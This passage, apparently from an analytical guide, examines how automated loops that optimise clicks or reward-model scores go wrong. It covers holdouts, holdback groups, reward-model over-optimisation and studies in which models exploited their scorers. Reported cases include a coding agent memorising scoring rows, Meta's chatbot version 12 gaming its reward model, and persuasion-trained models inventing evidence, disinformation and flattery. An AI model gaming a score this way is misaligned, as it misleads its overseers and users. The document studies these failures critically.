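The guarantee comes from counting the models the agent could have reached. If the seventh improvement comes on the 50th attempt, about 14 million sequences of "improved" and "not improved" could have led there. Each sequence leads to one model, so a holdout that is accurate for all 14 million models is accurate for whichever one the agent reaches. The error bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so with 5,000 items it grows only from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. That is tight enough to certify a large gain, but not a gain of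 1 or 2 points.

Such a rule fails if the agent can access the data another way. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score no matter what, the validation result was over 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one coding agent memorised the rows that determined its score. Adding a paragraph that told the agent a held-out set existed stopped this.

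Sharing a holdout among optimisers also weakens the protection it gives. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses. A company with ten optimisers, each running its own Ladder on the same questions, should plan for about ten times as many questions.

### SIREN and the score to report

After a search, a team usually has a shortlist of candidates and has to publish one number. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a procedure for this called SIREN:

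1. The team freezes the shortlist and takes a pool of test items that the search never used.
2. It splits the pool at random into two halves.
3. Scores on one half give each candidate a weight, with better candidates getting more.
4. The other half measures the candidates, and the team takes the weighted average.
5. The team repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results. A bootstrap over the test items supplies a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from selection.

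In simulations with 500 items and equally good candidates, the highest score was 1.5 points too high with 3 candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50. SIREN's average error stayed within 0.4 points. A team with 50 candidates beat a team with 3 on highest score 94% of the time, although its candidates were no better.

The tests on real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, using two tuning programs and four budgets, which gave 176 combinations. The highest score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning program, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of it.

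Most of that gap comes from how the reference value is defined, not from luck. The reference value is for a team that picks a candidate at random according to SIREN's weights, and the weights in these tests were nearly equal. A candidate that was 5 points more accurate got only about 5% more weight, so the reference value is close to the shortlist's average, which the best candidate should beat. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN.

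The boot shop uses only its winning headline, so it needs a forecast for that headline, not for a weighted mixture. It can get one by testing the winner alone in a new test. SIREN could weight the best candidate more heavily, but its intervals become less reliable as more of the weight goes to that candidate. In simulations where the procedure always picked the top scorer, the 95% intervals covered the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when two candidates were close.

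### Holdback groups

A holdback group is a random group of visitors who keep seeing the original headline while everyone else sees whatever the loop has accepted. This compares the first version directly with the latest one, so lucky measurements along the way don't affect the result. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) describes how LinkedIn excluded 2% of its members from more than 100 experiments to measure the combined effect of those experiments.

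Suppose the shop has grown to 20,000 visitors a day and puts 10,000 in each group. It sets an alarm for when the current headline falls two standard errors below the original. For an 80% chance of triggering the alarm at a planned check, the true loss has to be 2 + 0.84 = 2.84 standard errors. With a click-through rate of 2% and a loss of δ, each group needs

*n* = 2.84² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

visitors. For a single loss of 0.05 points, that is about 1.26 million, or 126 days. Eight such losses add up to 0.4 points, and the shop needs only about 19,800 visitors per group, or two days. A loss eight times as large takes a sixty-fourth of the traffic.

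Those eight losses came from the 20 rounds of bad headlines, in which the program's log recorded a gain of 1.1 points. A holdback group would show in two days that the log was wrong.

Few companies would keep half their visitors on an old version. A smaller group takes longer:

| Share of 20,000 daily visitors held back | Days to detect one loss | Days to detect eight losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 126 | 2 |
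| 5% | 666 | 10 |
| 2% | 1,613 | 25 |

As with any test that runs for weeks, the shop should schedule its checks in advance or use an anytime-valid test.

If the loop works, visitors in the holdback group don't get the improvements. If each of the eight changes had been a gain of 0.05 points, holding back half the visitors would lose 40 clicks a day, and holding back 5% would lose 4. Someone also has to keep the old version working. *SQR* (2018), a guide to rolling out changes, warns that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything, and advises starting one only with a clear question. At least the question is clear for an automated loop, since the holdout tests whether all its accepted changes have helped.

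Seasonal effects are a subtler problem. Both groups see the same weather, so a general fall in demand cancels out, but the difference between two headlines can depend on the time of year. "Waterproof boots for wet hills" may do better than another headline in November and worse in July. The shop's measurement would then combine the season's effect on an old headline with the loop's progress.

The groups can also contaminate each other. A visitor who browses on a phone and buys on a laptop may be counted in both. If a fifth of the holdback group has seen the new headline and responds as strongly as the group meant to see it, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth and takes about 56% longer to detect. On social networks contamination is unavoidable for a feature that connects two people, because it can't run if one of them is held back. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node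 Outcomes* (2026) calculates how much this dilutes the measured effect and shows how to correct for it. With 10% of users held back, everyone else gets the feature with at most 90% of their contacts on average.

Finally, the comparison measures only the combined effect of the accepted headlines. Five good changes can hide three bad ones, and an alarm doesn't show which change caused the loss. The shop would have to test the headlines separately to find out.

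### When the holdout measures the same proxy

"Boots up to 70% off" would pass nearly all of these checks if the shop measured only clicks, because its higher click-through rate is real. With 10,000 visitors a day in each group, a holdback comparison would confirm the gain in about a day. The Ladder and Thresholdout wouldn't catch the problem either, because they protect the accuracy of a score, and the click-through rate here is accurate.

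The same holdback group can reveal the fall in sales if the shop also counts sales. With 10,000 visitors a day in each group, detecting the fall takes about a month, so the shop has to keep the group in place for that long, even after the click results seem conclusive.

Harm to users sometimes shows up in the engagement score eventually. Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer quality filters, including those against clickbait. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but Sigerson and colleagues report that after two years they were less active than other users. A one-month holdout would have favoured removing the filters. Facebook's users could respond to a worse feed by using it less, but someone who buys walking boots once every five years has little chance to click less after a disappointing visit, so the shop's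 click data might never show the harm.

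## When a learned predictor of engagement supplies the score

Giving a thousand headlines 5,000 visitors each would take the boot shop 500 days. A reward model can score all thousand in seconds. This is a model trained on past data to predict which content people will engage with, and an optimiser can use its predictions in place of counted clicks. The score then contains a different kind of error:

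score = proxy + prediction error

Sampling noise shrinks as more visitors arrive and changes with each new group of them. Prediction error does neither.

### Training on past A/B tests

Most of these models learn from pairs. If "Waterproof boots for wet hills" beat "Our autumn boot range" in an old A/B test, the pair goes into the training data with the first headline marked as the winner. The reward model gives every text a number *r*, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

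P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

A score difference of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 0.3 means 57%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of −log P(winner beats loser) over all recorded pairs. This penalty is 0.56 for a winner that the model gave a 57% chance, and 2.1 for one it gave a 12% chance.

A predictor of engagement can be trained on raw click-through rates or on comparisons between pairs of texts. A dull headline shown to regular customers in a sale week can get more clicks than a good one shown to strangers, so a model trained on raw rates may learn about the sale instead of the wording. Comparing two headlines from the same A/B test reduces this risk because they share an audience and a week. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using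 Reinforcement Learning*, which describes AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisements at Meta. The predictor trained on raw rates was worse at ordering similar texts. The one they used for AdLlama was trained on about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their main text, with at least 2,000 views for each ad.

On pairs it had not seen, this reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time. That is a poor score, but some of the predictions marked wrong were probably right. If two ads have true rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and get 2,000 views each, the better one will record the lower rate about 29% of the time. A perfect predictor would appear to be right in only about 71% of such pairs.

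### Why a fixed error is worse than noise

A reward model's errors depend on features of the text, so a language model rewriting a headline can keep those features or add to them. It can't write a new headline with more of the luck that raises a headline's score on a given day, because that luck depends on who visited that day.

Suppose the shop's old headlines did well when they contained "free", because the shop was offering free delivery at the time. The reward model learns to add 0.3 to the score of any headline with "free" in it. The optimiser soon picks "Free boot advice", then "Free boot advice, free of charge", and so on. The loop doesn't need to detect the mistake to exploit it, because it keeps whatever scores higher and the reward model repeats the mistake in every round.

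Reusing a selection set causes a milder form of the same problem, because luck on fixed test items also carries over between rounds. But a reward model can score any text, including text quite unlike its training data, and each extra score takes almost no compute, so a search can go much further. Rescoring the winner doesn't help, because the same model returns the same number. The shop needs to test the winner on real visitors, or at least score it with a second model trained on different tests.

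### Picking winners at Upworthy

The best public data on how well models predict clicks comes from Upworthy, an American publisher that tested its headlines between 2013 and 2015. Its archive has 17,681 headline tests, with 277 million views and 3.7 million clicks. In one test, a headline about New York's last chance to preserve its water supply got 15 clicks from 2,675 views, while one about Yoko Ono standing in the way of gas fracking got 34 from 2,734.

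Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, checked how often various models could name the headline with the highest click-through rate in each test:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 33% |
| GPT-3.5, asked directly | 30–34% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 38–40% |
| Linear regression on OpenAI's numerical representations of the text | 46.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained further on Upworthy's tests | 46.9% |

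People found the task hard too. In a survey that used only pairs with a statistically significant difference, respondents did not do detectably better than chance.

These figures also somewhat understate how well the models do, because the headline that wins a test isn't always the best one. At Upworthy's average click rate of 1.35% and about 3,600 views per headline, a headline whose true click rate is 10% higher than its rival's wins only about 69% of the time. The models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

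A mediocre predictor can still save traffic if real clicks can override its predictions. Ye and colleagues treat each prediction as results from imaginary visitors. For example, a predicted rate of 1% might count as 10 clicks from 1,000 views, to which a bandit algorithm adds real views as they come in. They use past tests to set the number of imaginary visitors. In simulations on the Upworthy data with little traffic, this method got 8–9% more clicks than running an A/B test and then showing the winner. With more traffic, the gain over the A/B test fell to 4–5%. The gain over using the predictor alone was also 4–5%, because the predictor isn't updated with real clicks.

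In August 2026, Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used the same archive to test whether a model can do the harder task of estimating the size of an effect. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to predict the click-through rate of each headline and analysed the answers as if they were human clicks. They recovered 39% of the real effect. The bias was systematic, so more predictions would not have corrected it.

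Calibration against past human data fixed the problem, but only with some methods. A linear correction missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors, while random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which are more flexible, came within sampling error of it. Spotify also calls the archive a near-ideal case, with thousands of similar tests on short texts, which are quite unlike a test of a new page layout or a price change.

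### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard experiment on how far an optimiser can push against a reward model before the results get worse. Paying people to judge every text would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised language models against the smaller reward models, and checked the results with the large one.

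The simplest way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted score. To measure how far this moves the output from what the model originally wrote, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(text) × log( P(text) / Q(text) )

where Q is the original model's probability for each text and P is the probability after optimisation. For best-of-*n* this is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, the true score followed the curve

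*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

The first coefficient, α, is the benefit per unit of distance at the start, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it began at *d* = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Distance *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
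| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 takes sixty times as much computation and loses nearly a third of the benefit, while the predicted score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Optimisers can also use reinforcement learning, which retrains the language model to make high-scoring texts more likely. With this method, the curve was *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and falls but needs more divergence to do so. Larger reward models and more training pairs made the fall gentler. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs learned almost nothing, so a shop with forty old tests probably has too little data to train a useful one.

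Gao and colleagues think this fall comes mainly from texts unlike the training data. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may reward length itself, and the optimiser will keep adding words long after they have stopped helping. Ordinary noise would not produce such a fall. In the shrinkage formula for noisy headline scores, a higher score always means a higher expected true rate, though the expected rates differ by less than the scores do. Selecting harder among the same texts therefore brings smaller and smaller gains but does no harm.

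These were GPT-3 models, and no human being or click was involved in the final scores. But something similar has since turned up in advertising. Lee and colleagues, whose system at Meta writes and tests marketing messages, trained two reward models on separate sets of past experiments. One guided the rewriting and the other only judged the results. The table gives the average gain over the first drafts, on the *r* scale:

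| Scored by | After one round of rewriting | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guided the rewriting | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.277 |
| Separate judge | 0.355 | 0.221 | 0.160 |

More than half of the first round's gain, as measured by the separate judge, was lost by the third round. Meta's system therefore stops after one round. The actual loss could be larger than the table shows, because the judge is itself a reward model.

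### Errors with heavy tails

A common precaution is to subtract a KL-divergence penalty from the predicted score to keep the optimised model close to the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such a limit guarantees nothing in some cases. They write the predicted score as true value plus error and look at the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors above *t* become rare as *t* grows. The tail is light if the frequency of these errors falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^−*t*, and heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential, like 1/*t*³.

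Now imagine a cheating model. It writes exactly what the original wrote, except that texts with errors above *t*, which used to appear with a tiny probability *q*, now appear with probability *s* = 1/*t*. Each of them adds at least *t* to the predicted score, so the average prediction goes up by about 1 or more. The texts needn't be any better. The divergence is

*s* log(*s*/*q*) + (1 − *s*) log((1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*))

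which comes to:

| Size of error exploited (*t*) | Share of texts that cheat | Divergence, heavy tail (*q* = 1/*t*³) | Divergence, light tail (*q* = e^−*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With a heavy tail, the model can raise its average score by the same amount using rarer and more extreme texts, and the divergence shrinks towards zero. A cap of 0.05 on the divergence would exclude the first two rows but allow the worst one. With a light tail, the divergence stays near 1, so the cap works. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty increases the true value, without limit if the true value is unbounded.

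El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide for plain selection when the errors have a heavy power-law tail. A measure with a correlation of 0.9 to the goal can safely be used to select only about the top half of the options, and one with a correlation of 0.99 the top 14%. Selecting the best of a hundred headlines, or the top 1%, would require a correlation of 0.99995. When the errors are normally distributed, the measure loses its value only very slowly.

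Heavy-tailed error is not a practical worry for the click counts themselves, because a click-through rate lies between 0 and 1, and its sampling noise over thousands of visitors is close to normal and therefore light-tailed. The *r* values of a Bradley–Terry model have no such bounds, so a reward model could in principle have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, even after a deliberate search for texts that the models overrated. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it. The theorem also proves only that cheating models exist, not that training will produce one.

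Capping the reward would remove this risk but not over-optimisation, because a reward model can still be moderately wrong about many texts.

### Clicks from trained advert writers

An early system of this kind chose email subject lines at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT's subject lines did no better in tests than the first few words of the post, and in one example got only 56% as many clicks. The team trained a reward model on pairs from those tests and used it to choose between the two versions. Sessions rose by 1% and weekly users by 0.4%. Choosing between two texts gives the optimiser very little room to exploit the reward model's errors (best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.19). Nextdoor also monitored the reward model daily and retrained it when users' preferences shifted.

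AdLlama optimises much harder. Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise

predicted score − *b* × KL divergence − *a* × length

The researchers added the length penalty because training otherwise produced longer and longer ads. Even with the penalty, the text became repetitive or irrelevant after enough training steps, while the predicted score continued to rise. To deal with this, they used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose which saved version of the model to use.

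A ten-week trial in early 2024 then gave half of 34,849 American advertisers suggestions from AdLlama and the other half suggestions from a model trained to imitate good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so it is fairly clear that AdLlama did better, but uncertain by how much.

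It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations of their ads, and Meta's delivery system favours whichever variation performs best. More variations would probably have raised clicks somewhat even if the average text had been no better. This matters if the trial is read as a test of the reward model, though it hardly matters to an advertiser deciding whether to use the tool.

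Jiang and colleagues write that their true goal is the conversion rate, the number of purchases or similar actions per view. They used clicks as a proxy because conversions are so rare that the data would be far noisier. The boot shop faced the same trade-off between clicks and sales. Jiang and colleagues report no sales, but they still call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment.

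### Choosing a shortlist instead of a winner

Lee and colleagues use their predictor, a reward model, more cautiously. For each human-written message, a language model writes five variants and the reward model ranks them. The language model then writes five more based on that ranking, and the reward model ranks all ten. The top variants from many such runs go to human reviewers and then into a live test, where real users' responses determine the result.

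Their main test had 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 by people and 40 by the AI system, and 5.1 million recipients. The predictor's favourite finished 43rd. The version that people opened most was 19th in the predictor's ranking. Six versions, all from the AI system, beat the best human one:

| Predictor's top… | Of the six winners, it contained | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|
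| 10 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 5 | 3.6 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that such a model should be used to draw up a wide shortlist, and the live test to choose from it. The advice is sensible, but the table is weak evidence that the predictor ranks versions well. Thirty versions chosen at random would include at least five of the six winners about 22% of the time. However, the predictor had already helped to choose the 40 AI versions, so much of its benefit may have come before this ranking began.

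The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human version, which is the paper's headline result. But the AI version was the best of 40 and the human version the best of 10, and the paper doesn't correct for this difference in group size. If all 50 open rates came from the same normal distribution, the best of 40 would on average be 2.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10 only 1.54, so the best AI version would still tend to have the higher open rate.

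The size of this advantage depends on how much the versions differ. Figures from the paper's simulation imply that the best human email was at most about 4% above the human average, so the human versions were much alike. Forty emails with that little variation would beat ten by only a percentage point or two, so the unequal numbers alone can't explain a 45% lift. A better explanation is that the AI versions varied much more. The same simulation implies that sending 30 of them and the 10 human emails equally often would have earned about as many opens as sending everyone the best human email.

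The winner's curse also inflates the figure a little. With roughly 34,000 recipients per version in the first batch, the inflation should be a few per cent unless very few people opened the emails. Two further campaigns gave lifts of 46.7% and 36.2%, again with more AI versions than human ones. The gain in opens is therefore probably large and real, but Lee and colleagues don't report purchases.

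### CharacterFlywheel and its twelfth version

The most detailed account of a reward model going wrong in a live product also comes from Meta. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a language model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, they collected recent conversations, had annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, trained reward models on those choices, and used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score.

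Before release, they calculated a predicted win rate, which is how often the reward model scores the new version's reply above the old version's. They calculated it separately for conversations with the public and for internal conversations with staff and contractors. They then ran a seven-day A/B test on each of the eight versions after the public launch. "Breadth" measures how regularly people engaged during the week, and "depth" measures how much people engaged, counting only those who engaged at all.

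| Version | Predicted win rate, public | Predicted win rate, internal | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
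| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the best predicted engagement on public conversations but the worst on internal ones, and real engagement did not rise. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the model to produce responses for which the reward model was unreliable. The fall in depth has a margin of error of plus or minus 2.7 points, so the interval only just excludes zero, and one of the 16 results in the table could do that by chance. The evidence that the predicted gain did not appear is much stronger than the evidence of harm.

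The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to November 2024 was correct on 54.6% of the pairs that annotators produced in live chats for the next batch, from December. After retraining with that batch included, its accuracy was 66.9%. Fresh conversations helped the chatbot's training too. In an A/B test, a version trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations had 10.6% more depth than one trained on prompts from earlier versions.

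### Emojis and thumbs-up

Nie and colleagues partly blame version 12's result on heavy use of emojis. Their table doesn't really support this, since it lists emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies and 20.2% of version 10's. To test where emojis come from, they removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so the model could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training.

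They explain this by saying that a language model copies the style of earlier turns in a conversation, so training can amplify whatever is already there. They now remove emojis from the conversations used in training as well as from the reward model's input. Another possibility is that the reward model gave higher scores to an excitable tone, and emojis came with that tone even though they were hidden from the reward model.

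They had also hoped to use the public's reactions as a reward, by training models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up. These predictors turned out to have several biases:

- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over useful questions.
- They often give it at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good nights, so the predictor favours flattery. OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT.
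- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different share of positive reactions from others, so the predictor can score well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the reply.
- The predictor gives too much weight to how happy the user already was before the reply.

More thumbs-up data would make the predictor better at reproducing these habits. Nie and colleagues cited the biases and version 12's failure as their reasons for no longer using the predicted reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They now use the predictions only as an extra score when choosing which sample replies to train on.

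### The 65% ceiling

After version 12, Nie and colleagues adopted a rule to keep the predicted win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They write that versions 13 to 15 followed this rule, and that the return of positive results validates the approach.

Version 14 exceeded the 65% ceiling, with a predicted win rate of 68.1% on public conversations, and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11, at 66.5%, had also done very well. If the ceiling had applied from the start, it would have blocked two of the three most successful versions along with the one failure.

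Three good versions in a row would be weak evidence for the rule even if all three had followed it. Four of the first five versions after launch had increased depth, and a process with that success rate will produce three successes in a row about half the time without any new rule. The team had also changed its instructions to annotators, its mix of training data and its use of thumbs-up predictions, and any of these could have helped.

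The gap between the two predicted win rates looks like a more promising warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Nie and colleagues now watch for such gaps too. There is good reason to expect them to be informative, because a real improvement should show up in both sets of conversations, while an exploited error may show up in only one. But this pattern also comes from a single failure that was already known. To test either rule, someone would have to set the threshold in advance, then run small A/B tests of versions that break the rule to see whether they do worse.

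## When more engagement is not what anyone wanted

Suppose the boot shop has unlimited visitors and counts real clicks, with no reward model in between. Sampling noise and prediction error are then zero, but its headlines can still get worse because the click-through rate is only a proxy.

### Clarity and exaggeration

Imagine that the language model can edit a headline in two ways. It can make the headline clearer, as in "Waterproof leather boots for wet hills", or it can exaggerate, as in "The last boots you'll ever need". The effects, with invented numbers, are:

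| Edit | Clicks per 1,000 visitors | Value to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | +1 | +1 |
| Exaggeration | +3 | −2 |

Value is in arbitrary units and covers everything the shop cares about, including returned boots and lost regulars. In each round, the program tests one edit of each kind against the other and keeps the one with more clicks. Starting from a click-through rate of 2%, the average results are:

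| Visitors per headline | Chance of keeping the exaggeration | Change in clicks per 1,000 | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (coin toss) | 50% | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 500 | 59% | +2.17 | −0.76 |
| 5,000 | 75% | +2.50 | −1.26 |
| 50,000 | 98% | +2.97 | −1.95 |
| Unlimited | 100% | +3.00 | −2.00 |

More traffic makes the outcome worse, and the shop would do better choosing by coin toss than running the test. Noise helps the shop here, because it makes the program worse at finding whatever earns the most clicks.

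A stricter acceptance rule doesn't help either. If the shop tests each edit against the old headline with 10,000 visitors per arm, the clearer headline passes a 5% significance test about 13% of the time and the exaggerated one about 44%.

The model assumes that exaggeration earns more clicks than clarity, and that the program will discover this. Several recent studies have looked for this pattern in real language models.

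### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models had three tasks: selling electronics from Amazon listings, writing campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and writing social media posts about news articles. Training went like this:

1. The model receives a listing, biography or article, with an instruction to be compelling but stay faithful to it.
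2. It writes two versions of the message.
3. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 characters, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character comments on both versions and chooses one.
4. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trains on the version that most characters chose. In text feedback, it also learns to predict their comments.

El and Zou used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the tests, the simulated audience chose between messages from the trained and untrained models. The gain is the trained model's share of those choices minus 50%, in percentage points.

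GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. It counted a message as disinformation only if the message contained a number that wasn't in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. A sales pitch counted as misrepresentation if it would probably be considered an unfair or deceptive practice. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the listing didn't mention the material. El and Zou also labelled 20 messages by hand for each type of harm. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for four of the types, and on 16 for unsafe encouragement.

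In the table, each pair of gains gives rejection fine-tuning first and text feedback second:

| Harm | Model | Gain (points) | Harm rate before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | +0.1, +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | +6.3, +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | +2.4, +3.0 | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
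| Elections: populist language | Llama | +4.2, +4.9 | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | +2.4, +3.0 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | +4.2, +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | +5.4, +7.5 | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | +2.8, +2.4 | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | +5.4, +7.5 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
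| Social media: disinformation | Llama | +2.8, +2.4 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the untrained models. Both exceptions were for Llama on social media, where disinformation fell although its posts became more popular.

### How much harm, and for how much gain

El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which look dramatic when the starting rate is low. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. If the posts are independent, that increase is roughly four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57.1% with rejection fine-tuning, but that was an increase from about 9 pitches to 15, which is only about one standard error.

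The overall pattern is therefore more convincing than most of the individual results, but it is less consistent with a different audience. When El and Zou gave the simulated readers only demographics such as age, sex and income instead of a biography, harm rose in 13 of 20 comparisons. It rose in all eight comparisons for misrepresentation and populist language, but in only five of the twelve for other harms.

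The gains and harms don't match up neatly, although the word "bargain" suggests that the models traded honesty for success. Qwen's misrepresentation rose with almost no gain in sales. With the second audience, its pitches gained 7.75 points after text feedback, but misrepresentation hardly changed.

The abstract obscures some of this by combining results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain with the rises in harm from Qwen, whose own gain was 2.4%. Only the social media figures come from a single model and method. El and Zou kept the abstract's figures when they presented the paper at the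 machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

"Increase in sales" also overstates the result. Each simulated customer had to buy one of the two products, so a better pitch could take sales from the other product but couldn't increase total sales.

For Llama's sales pitches with text feedback, training added about three misleading pitches per 1,024. Even if those three had won every choice, they would account for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain, so nearly all of it must have come from pitches that the check didn't flag. Some of those may still have exaggerated in ways that GPT-4o missed, since a vague phrase like "high-quality materials" is hard to call false.

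El and Zou tested these same Llama pitches on 38 people, asking which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy each of 49 products. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2% (p = 0.00016). The p-value assumes that the choices were independent, although 19 people answered each question. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.1, the result would be about 2.3 standard errors above chance instead of 3.8, which is still significant.

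The gain probably carries over to people's stated preferences. But nobody in the experiment spent money or received a product, so they had no chance to find out that a claim was false. El and Zou note that real users might penalise fabricated information, which would make the harm less profitable.

### Stronger training with a simulated juror

The harm was much larger when researchers rewarded persuasion directly and trained for longer. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had language models play the prosecutor in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence for each case. Another model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The reward was the rise in that probability over three rounds of argument, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

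Training raised a 4-billion-parameter prosecutor's average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 with a sceptical juror who started at 10%. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The model also invented more when it later had to sell houses or give nutrition advice, tasks it was not trained on.

The tactics most strongly associated with a large shift included false evidence and pressure on the juror, as well as some legitimate ones such as logical argument. The reward did not separate the two kinds, just as click-through rate does not separate clarity from exaggeration.

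Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

- *Instructions and clean examples.* Telling the model which tactics were forbidden, in some cases after training it on honest arguments, reduced forbidden tactics by 6% to 45% at the start. Most of the benefit disappeared during 100 steps of training for persuasion.
- *Spotting fabrications.* The model learned to recognise invented evidence almost perfectly but used forbidden tactics about as often as before.
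- *A penalty in the reward.* Subtracting 0.3 for each forbidden tactic reduced their use by more than half. With clean examples from a stronger model as well, the reduction was 60% to 72%.

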